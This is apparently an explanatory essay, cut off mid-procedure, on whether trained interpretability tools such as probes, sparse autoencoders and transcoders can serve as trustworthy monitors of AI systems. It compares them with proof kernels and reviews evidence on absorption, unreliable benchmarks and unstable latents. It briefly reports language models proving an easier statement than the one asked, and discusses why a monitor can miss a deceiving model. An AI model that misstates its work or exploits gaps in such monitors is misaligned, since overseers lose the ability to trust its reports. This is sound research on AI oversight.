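# Can trained interpretability tools be trusted as non-agentic oversight instruments?

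## How a proof checker earns trust, and why learned tools differ

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model as it computes an answer. Researchers build instruments that take in the internal state of the model under study, called the target model, and return a reading, which may be a score, a list of concepts or an English sentence. Probes are small classifiers that test for one chosen property, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break the internal state into thousands or millions of components, nearly all of which are zero for any given word. Transcoders use the same kind of components to imitate one step of the model's computation. Automated explainers are language models that describe in words what a component, or the internal state itself, represents.

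Much of the interest in these instruments comes from the need to oversee AI systems. People already supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and many researchers expect people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Reading the output is not enough when a system can write a convincing answer that is wrong. Examining the system's internals with an instrument provides another source of evidence, and a simple instrument, such as a probe that multiplies some numbers and returns a score, does not seem to be another AI with plans of its own. But all these instruments are trained, often with the help of other AI systems, and it is not obvious what would justify believing their readings.

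### The regress of overseers

Suppose a laboratory's staff cannot check an AI system's work, so they use a second AI system to check it. They then need a reason to trust the second system. If they cannot assess it either, they need a third system to check the second, and then something to check the third.

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that no verifier can be fully verified. He cites an estimate that at least a third of published mathematics papers contain errors, and the people and programs that check proofs also make mistakes. A checker can't reliably certify itself, because a bug could make it report that it has no bugs. Yampolskiy concludes that further checking raises the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100%. He adds that the chain of verifiers usually ends with a single human, whose own workings nobody can verify. He argues that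 AI can't be fully verified either, because an AI system can serve as a verifier.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the regress a mathematical form. The argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds of every program or of none. Gumbau Mezquita then imagines a series of supervisors, each auditing the system below it. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits inspects only part of that system's behaviour, so it can miss a violation in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem is itself a general, self-modifying system, so Rice's theorem applies to it too, and adding another supervisor above it still leaves the top one uncertified.

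Even if all of this is right, it covers less than it seems to. The theorem about the tower concerns verdicts on whole systems, over every possible input and through every future self-modification, and it assumes supervisors that rewrite themselves. An overseer who wants to know whether one particular answer is right needs much less. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on every program, but a proof about a particular program is still possible. Proof checkers work on these narrower problems.

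### Checking an answer without trusting its source

Someone looking by hand for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 would try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. Checking the answer "89 times 97" takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. No publicly known method can factor a well-chosen six-hundred-digit number in a practical time on existing computers, but a laptop can multiply two three-hundred-digit numbers almost instantly.

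Multiplying two proposed factors of 8,633 shows whether they are correct, whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI system trying to mislead its user. So the user has to trust only the multiplication, not the source of the factors. The wording of the request still matters, because without the condition "both greater than 1", the useless answer "1 times 8,633" would pass. A failed check shows that this pair is wrong, but not whether the number has any such factors.

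The pair (89, 97) is a certificate, which is evidence supplied with an answer so that a simple checker can confirm the answer without relying on whoever produced it. Complexity theorists use this idea to define the class of problems called NP. Yampolskiy's catalogue of verifiers notes that a problem belongs to NP when some algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the running time stays below a fixed power of the problem's size. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to mathematical proof. A search process produces a proof, and a small program checks it. Because the checker does not depend on the search, a human, a hand-written routine or an AI can do the searching.

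### Two designs for a proof kernel

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a machine can check every step. The proof kernel is the only part that decides whether a step is valid. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, connects the kernel's design to the regress. Complex products need tools to verify them, those tools need verifying too, and for the chain to stop, the last tool "must have a basic simplicity".

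One way to make a proof checker trustworthy is the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began work on the early proof checker Automath in 1967. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that a system meeting this criterion stores the full low-level proof so that an independent program can check it later. That program only has to confirm that every step obeys one of a small number of logical rules, so it can stay small even when the proof runs to megabytes. Some checkers have fewer than a thousand lines of core code, and anyone who distrusts the existing checker can write another.

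In the early 1970s, Robin Milner and his collaborators at Stanford and Edinburgh developed a system called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). They made "theorem" a data type, and a program could obtain a value of that type only by taking an axiom or by applying an inference rule to theorems it already had. For example, one rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Any other attempt to construct a theorem fails because ML, the programming language Milner's group designed for this purpose, enforces strict types. Users can write search procedures of any length and quality on top of these few rules. A buggy procedure may find nothing, or find a theorem nobody wanted, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the rules are sound and the language implementation enforces them.

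LCF does not need to keep the proof, which saves a great deal of memory, but users also have to trust the ML compiler. Storing the proof takes up space but lets anyone re-examine it years later with a different program on a different machine.

Neither design delivers the certainty that Yampolskiy says is out of reach, because compilers and chips can fail and people reading code can miss errors. Still, a kernel is a counterexample to the idea that each further checker is as doubtful as the last. The system that searches for proofs may be enormous and unreadable, but the kernel that checks them is short enough for many people to read in full, and once they have, adding another overseer helps little.

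The arrangement has so far held up as AI systems have taken over the writing of proofs, and readers who distrust the AI can still run the checker. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that people no longer need to write code for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, because AI can generate it. Its example was a complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by the AI company Anthropic the week before, which "hardly caused a stir".

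Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee described in 1996, extends the same approach from theorems to software. Their example was a packet filter, a small piece of machine code that a user gives the operating system to sort network traffic. The filter runs with full privileges, so a malicious one could corrupt the whole machine. To prevent this, the operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that the filter may touch only the packet and its own scratch memory. The supplier proves that the code satisfies the policy and attaches the proof. The operating system checks the proof once and runs the code at full speed with no further monitoring. If an attacker alters the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code still satisfies the policy and is harmless in that respect. An interpretability tool that supplied a proof of this kind with each reading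 would give overseers very strong grounds to trust the reading, however the tool had produced it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a Lean proof, it is small. In *Trust*, ammkrn points out that a proof doesn't have to be compiled into an executable program, so a user relies only on the particular kernel that checks it. To this we should add the machine the kernel runs on. The trusted base grows when someone compiles a verified program and runs it. The blogger kirancodes tested lean-zip, a compression library with Lean proofs, using AFL, a fuzzer that feeds software large amounts of malformed input. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file triggered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs share. No proof about the library could have prevented this, because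 the bug was in the runtime beneath it.

AFL also found a fault in lean-zip's own code. The archive parser read a size field from the file and passed it on without validating it, which allowed a denial-of-service attack. This fault is more instructive because it arose where nobody had stated a requirement. Slides from Lean (2026) show a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original. The theorem guarantees this for files the compressor produced, but it doesn't cover a file that an attacker wrote by hand.

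A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a system with an easy partial remedy. The owner of the session keeps the original statement, and the final check compares the finished proof against it, so a certificate for an easier formula fails. Someone still has to read the original statement and decide whether it means what they intended, because no kernel can check that.

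Kernels have had bugs too. Lean (2026) fixed one on July 28, 2026 that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted. Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual defence is to run several independently written kernels on the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. But an adversary may be able to exploit a different bug in each kernel. The Rust-language kernel nanoda did not have the bug fixed on July 28, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

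### Four properties that people run together

Yampolskiy defines a verifier as "an agent" capable of checking a proof, and his list of verifiers includes individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, computer programs and hypothetical superintelligences. For a general theory of checking that may be harmless. For oversight it hides the question of what makes a proof kernel trustworthy, because a kernel has four properties that need not come together:

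- Its execution is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output.
- It is non-agentic. It computes an output from an input without pursuing goals or choosing actions over time.
- It is small, in the sense that a person can read all of it and see why it works.
- It has a specification, a written account of which outputs are correct that does not itself depend on the program.

A trained neural network with fixed weights can have the first two of these and lack the others. It gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input, at least if the hardware performs the arithmetic in the same order. A network that maps a vector to a score also has no goals in any ordinary sense. These two properties are not enough to make a tool trustworthy, since a stopped clock has both.

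A proof checker does not have to be deterministic, and some good ones use random numbers. If a random spot check catches a false proof at least half the time, then twenty independent spot checks miss it less than once in a million tries. Such a checker is acceptable because somebody can prove this bound. Non-agency does help, because a tool without goals will not wait until the stakes are high to deceive its overseer. But it can still be wrong, including in a systematic way that an agent elsewhere learns to exploit.

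A learned tool can look smaller than it is because its code is short. The code that runs a sparse autoencoder fits on a page, and a programmer can confirm that it multiplies the right matrices. But the tool's output also depends on the numbers in those matrices, perhaps billions of them, and the programmer can't tell why they have those values by reading them.

The missing specification is the more serious gap. Imagine a network that somebody has trained to factor large numbers. Its weights are as unreadable as any other network's, and this does not matter at all, because "two whole numbers greater than 1 with this product" is a complete account of a correct answer and multiplication tests it. A separate small checker makes up for the size of the network. Now imagine a network that somebody has trained to report whether a language model is being deceptive. The developer can state the training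 objective exactly, for example agreement with human labels on ten thousand transcripts. That objective is a target for the average over those transcripts. It does not define deception for a new case, and so there is nothing for a small checker to compute. (Researchers can prove some statements about what a neural network computes, but "honest" has no accepted formal definition to prove anything against.)

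### Activations, layers and features

An interpretability instrument takes in numbers from inside a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of typically thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an updated vector for every token, using information from other tokens and a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The vector computed at a given layer and token is called an activation, and it changes with the text.

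Many researchers work on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, because a single entry in an activation seldom means anything a person can name. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction that stands for one concept, and the size of the activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, with a toy activation of (2, 1, 0) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0.

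Anyone can check that sum, just as anyone can check 89 × 97. But checking it does not establish that the direction stands for flattery, French, or any other concept. That label needs separate evidence about how the model behaves. The directions are also hard to find. Models seem to represent many more concepts than their activations have entries, so the directions overlap, and researchers usually train another network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. Each sparse autoencoder unit meant to capture one feature is called a latent, but training can produce a latent that responds to several concepts or to only part of one.

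### Four questions for an instrument

The comparison with a kernel suggests what an overseer should ask before relying on any of these tools.

1. What is fixed by design? The architecture of an instrument guarantees some things whatever happens in training. A sparse autoencoder can have a hard limit on how many latents are active at once, and a linear probe can never do more than take a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. A person can confirm these facts by reading the code.

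2. What is learned? This covers the directions, the thresholds and the words an explainer tends to choose, and also where they came from: the training data, the AI systems that labelled the data, and in some cases the target model itself, since some instruments begin as copies of it.

3. Which score vouches for the reading? One common score is reconstruction, which measures how closely the instrument's output reproduces the original activation, usually as the fraction of variance explained. An overseer mostly wants faithfulness, which is agreement between an explanation and what the target model actually computes. A tool can have an excellent score for reconstruction while the label on one of its latents is wrong.

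4. Which small check could expose an error? Often the best candidate is an intervention: change the activation deliberately and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. A check of this sort can catch a confabulation, a fluent claim in an explanation that is false of the thing explained. If a procedure is simple enough for a person to read, and its correctness suffices for trusting the reading whatever the learned parts do, the instrument has a checkable core. Without one, an overseer has to fall back on the instrument's track record, and on a guess about how far the next case resembles the old ones.

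## What sparse autoencoders learn and what their scores show

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, the code, with one number for each latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code. With x for the activation, z for the code and x̂ for the rebuilt activation, the two steps are:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training. In the basic design, f replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires on an activation when its number in the code is above zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so the rebuilt activation is a sum, for example 3.1 times the direction of latent 502 plus 0.8 times the direction of latent 40,117, and so on for each latent that fires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues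 (2026) trained autoencoders of this kind on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google whose activations have 2,304 entries. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents, of which around 160 fired at a time in the main comparison.

Training looks for the matrices and vectors that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many millions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

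The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the original activation and the rebuilt one. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ, a number the developer chooses. The standard recipe also holds every latent's direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty without making the code sparser, by making the directions longer and the code's entries smaller.

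Many newer designs replace the penalty with a rule for which numbers in the code to keep. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest numbers in each code and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of activations, so one activation can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries of latents inside larger ones and train each dictionary to rebuild the activation.

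However training turns out, a sparse autoencoder's latent activations are never negative, its output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, and a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 never has more than 64 latents firing. The reconstruction error is almost a certificate, since anyone can add up the reported latents and see how much of the activation is missing. Training determines which directions the latents have and which texts make them fire, but the loss has no term for whether the target model uses those directions separately or for what they mean.

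### Two ways to rebuild the same activation

A two-dimensional example shows how the loss can favour the wrong answer. Suppose a model's activation moves one unit along the horizontal axis when a text is in French, and one unit along the vertical axis when it is a contract. A French contract then gives the activation (1, 1).

An autoencoder whose latents point along the two axes rebuilds this exactly, with each latent at 1 and a total code size of 2. An autoencoder with one latent along the diagonal, the direction (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it exactly, with a code size of about 1.41. Since neither has any reconstruction error, they differ only in the penalty, which is about 30% lower for the diagonal. The diagonal also has the lower penalty if we count active latents instead of adding up their sizes, because it uses one latent instead of two. So training favours a "French contract" latent,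 although the model itself handles language and document type separately.

No multiple of the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) equals (1, 0), the activation of a French poem. An autoencoder with only two latents, trained on plenty of French poems and English contracts, would therefore keep the axes. With a third latent, it could keep both axes and add the diagonal, which would reduce its sparsity penalty whenever the two features occurred together. Real autoencoders have tens of thousands of latents, so they have room for many such combinations.

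### Absorption

In a variant of this example, one feature never occurs without the other. The horizontal axis stands for "starts with S" and the vertical axis for "is the word *short*". The activation is (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for every other S-word. Two latents, one along the horizontal axis and one along the diagonal, can reconstruct both activations exactly, with a lower sparsity penalty than latents along the two axes. Anyone inspecting the horizontal latent would label it "starts with S" because it fires on "sun", "seven" and "sister", but it doesn't fire on "short".

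Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this effect feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They first produced it in a toy setting with four known features. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made a specific feature, present 5% of the time, fire only alongside a general one, present 25% of the time. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. At those rates, absorption lowers the average code size for the pair from 0.30 to about 0.27. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption reduces the loss in this setting, so a longer training run or a better optimiser would not remove it.

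The "short" example comes from a real sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In this autoencoder, latent 6510 tracks words beginning with S fairly well, but it stays at zero on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues tested this by switching latent 1085 off, which sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

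They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and more of it in those with more latents or sparser codes. Their measure misses some cases because it counts only those in which the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates.

Spelling made a good test because anyone can list the words that start with S and look for gaps, which isn't possible for deception. A "deception" latent may fire on most of the lies an auditor tries but fail to fire on a particular kind of lie that has its own latent. People usually inspect a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and this would not reveal the gap.

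### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't count how many of them an autoencoder has found. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from known features. For the features, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and they made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. For each true direction, the researchers found the closest latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

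In the easier version, all 3,200 features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 features had a latent with similarity above 0.8. TopK, by contrast, recovered 99.9% of the features. In the harder version, feature frequencies varied widely, as in real text, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

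The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. This makes sense because the loss averages error over all activations, so missing a feature that appears once in 316,000 activations barely raises it. Explained variance is averaged in the same way, so it barely falls when an autoencoder misses a rare feature. This bias is a problem for oversight because the behaviour an overseer most wants to catch may be rare in the autoencoder's training text.

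These numbers may not carry over to real models, because the artificial features fire independently and real ones do not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial test in which features are correlated and form hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on it too, and the ranking stayed the same. The average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others, whose explained variance was still at least 0.77. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the same artificial data with the recommended settings and got average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin's averages cover one-to-one matched pairs, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they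 suggest that the size of the failure depends a good deal on the set-up and that the 7–9% figure isn't fixed.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores on real activations would fall if part of the autoencoder learned nothing. They built three restricted versions. The first had a random decoder whose directions stayed fixed during training. In the second, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder, so chance determined which activations a latent responded to, and training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

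Besides explained variance, the evaluation used three common tests. The interpretability test has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description which texts activate it. Sparse probing takes the single latent that best separates texts with some property from texts without it, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts. Causal editing transfers latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

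The headline comparison looks bad for trained autoencoders. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the best baseline was not the same one each time, as the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
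| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline did about as well as full training on every score. Across two models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each of these scores, with three training runs per version. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. It is therefore fairer to say that the baselines came close to full training than that they "match" it, as the paper does. The random decoder also had some advantage, because its directions came from a distribution with the same overall spread as real activations.

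The version that stayed near its random start is less random than it sounds, because a direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component. The researchers then raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that share to a little under 10%. Explained variance dropped to 0.69 and sparse probing to 0.64, while causal editing only slipped to 0.68. So the objection matters somewhat for reconstruction but not much for editing.

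These crippled tools score well partly because the interpretability and sparse probing tests look only at when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Chanin ran a control in which he shuffled the decoder of a good Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that every latent had some other latent's direction. The result was useless for rebuilding activations, but its interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and its sparse probing score, here with five latents, went from 0.858 to 0.857. Two of Korznikov and colleagues' three baselines have a freely trained encoder, so high scores for those two are about what one should expect.

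Random encoders are a harsher test, and there the gap is wider. About 30% of the latents in the random-encoder baseline had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the average for full training was 0.90. Chanin also tested an autoencoder with random weights and the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.694 on interpretability and 0.744 on sparse probing, well below the trained one. Training evidently does something, though 0.744 for pure noise is high enough to mislead anyone who doesn't know it. (Researchers have found a similar problem with autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models, whose latents can also receive plausible labels.)

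A broken autoencoder can also score well above zero on causal editing. On Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, one of the random-decoder baselines explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. This is probably because an edit that changes nothing earns close to half marks for leaving all the other facts intact. The editing score therefore barely distinguishes a working autoencoder from a broken one on that model.

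Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. That seems right, but it weakens their claim that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact. They base that claim on handicapped TopK autoencoders also scoring close to trained ones on real activations. If the scores don't measure whether an autoencoder has found the true features, close scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

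### An audit of the benchmarks

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin, one of its developers, audited six of its measures in 2026. He tested whether each measure gives the same result twice, whether its score improves as an autoencoder trains, and whether it agrees with the known truth in artificial data.

To measure repeatability, he ran every test five times on one unchanged Gemma Scope autoencoder, varying only the random seed of the test. Any spread in the results is then pure noise. From the spread he worked out how far apart two autoencoders must score, on a single run each, before the difference means anything:

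| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The measures in the last two rows performed worst. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender, because they always coincided in its training data. The test switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of four professions, switches off the latents that matter most to one of them, and checks whether that classifier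 loses more accuracy than the other three.

Both measures fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents, which would mean that training made the autoencoders worse. Spurious correlation removal fell even at its standard setting of 10 latents for two of the four autoencoders in that experiment. It also did badly on artificial data, where 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders outscored a perfect one that Chanin built by copying in the true features. At 500 latents, its correlation with the true quality of the directions was −0.64. Chanin recommends that people stop using either measure.

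A version of sparse probing called sae-probes performed best. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original's 5 and tunes its classifiers more carefully. It distinguished very different autoencoders well, but it distinguished variants of the same architecture poorly, and developers usually need to compare such variants. Among four Matryoshka variants, only 7 of 34 measures detected a difference distinguishable from chance, and 4 of those 7 were plain reconstruction measures.

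Even the best measure, sae-probes, has limits that matter for oversight. Shuffling the decoder did not lower its score, so the score gives no information about the directions a user would need for an intervention. Sparse probing also saturates. On the artificial data, almost every trained autoencoder was over 99% accurate with 16 latents, while the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Finally, all these measures assess a whole autoencoder, so a good average doesn't show that a particular latent means what its label suggests.

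### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If autoencoders uncovered a fixed list of features in the target model, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of the two runs as closely as possible and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

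When an autoencoder with 131,000 latents was trained on Llama 3 8B in separate runs, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The figure was 42% for an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Comparing more runs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Adding latents reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the basic sparsity penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK ones, which makes it harder to call TopK the better design based on its results with artificial data.

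Some of the latents that failed to recur were interpretable. One run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with an interpretability score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no sign that the citation latent was missing.

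*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), a later and larger study, reports more reassuring results. Across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. GPT-2 is a small model, the autoencoders had only 16,384 latents, and two latents needed only similar decoder directions to count as a match, so the gap from 30% isn't surprising. Most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

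The unstable latents differed individually between runs, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean that every run produces the same plane but uses different directions to describe it. This consistency is better than noise, but it doesn't help someone who wants to name one direction and monitor it, because another run would have produced a different one.

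Overseers can easily test a latent by retraining the autoencoder with new seeds and seeing whether the latent reappears, a little like checking one proof with several independent kernels. If a latent labelled "intends to deceive" appears in only one run out of ten, it is probably a poor basis for a monitor. Appearing in all ten is weaker evidence than agreement between kernels, because all these autoencoders minimise the same loss, and absorption lowers that loss whatever the seed.

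### Better designs, better tests, or lower ambitions

Some evidence supports the view that these faults come from current designs and that researchers can fix them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most reliably and built a new autoencoder from them. After brief further training, it was more stable than a standard autoencoder and explained almost as much variance.

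*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that fires on a text may not fire when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Only the k highest latents fire, and a small change in wording can push a competitor ahead of it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare feature still fired after a paraphrase from 0.65 to 0.50. Rare features here are those that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, and the averages exclude anything rarer. An extra training term that keeps the original latents ranked above their close competitors recovered 8.8 percentage points on texts not used to develop it.

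These repairs are real improvements, but each one addresses the fault its designers could measure. None of them removes the advantage absorption has under the loss, and Chanin and colleagues found that changing the number of latents or the level of sparsity was not enough to eliminate absorption.

A second response is to build stronger tests that can reveal real improvements. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose their artificial data as a minimum requirement. The data consists of sparse sums of fixed directions, as the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will work, because real activations may not have this structure. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new design should also train the three handicapped versions and report the difference in scores on every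 measure. This would take three extra training runs and would stop people from crediting training with a score that random parts can reach.

The third reply is to drop the idea that there is one true list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They contrast this with the older hope of listing every feature in a model and then checking properties such as "a model will never lie". Such a check needs a complete list, since a single missing feature could be the one that matters. If the list changes with the seed, omits rare features and has gaps where absorption has occurred, then an inactive "deception" latent is very weak evidence of honesty.

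On this view, sparse autoencoders can still be useful even where a simple probe detects a chosen property more accurately, because they can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. Suppose an auditor examining a model before release sees an unexpected latent activate while the model writes its answer. The auditor can read other texts that activate the latent, then switch it off and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that result is equally good evidence whether the latent came from careful training or luck. Similarly, LCF's search procedures can be unreliable because its rules check whatever they find. But an LCF rule determines whether a step is valid, while an intervention shows only that a latent affects the answer, not what the latent means.

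## Transcoders and the circuits drawn from them

An overseer who knows that a latent affects an answer may still want to know what steps the model took to reach it. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to showing this because they only describe the activation at one point in the model. Transcoders imitate the computation that leads from one point to the next.

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output. With x for the input, z for the code and ŷ for the prediction, the loss is:

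loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The units are again latents, though many papers call them features. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained both kinds of tool on an image generator, using the same architecture and changing only the objective. At the same sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate as the other tools or slightly more so. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports a similar result for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

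A transcoder can predict every output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP it imitates. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, points out that autoencoders don't have this problem, because their directions may be awkward but still describe what the activation contains.

### From a transcoder to a graph

The best-known use of transcoders is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which applies cross-layer transcoders to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the vector at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%.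 The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts it got wrong.) Small errors at each layer feed into the next, so they build up. To study one particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

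1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction and add back an error term, MLP(x) − ŷ. There is one such term for each token and layer, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes, and it stays constant from then on.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token takes from each earlier token. They also freeze the normalisation denominators, by which the model divides each vector to control its size.
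4. They calculate how much each active latent contributes directly to each later latent and to the output.

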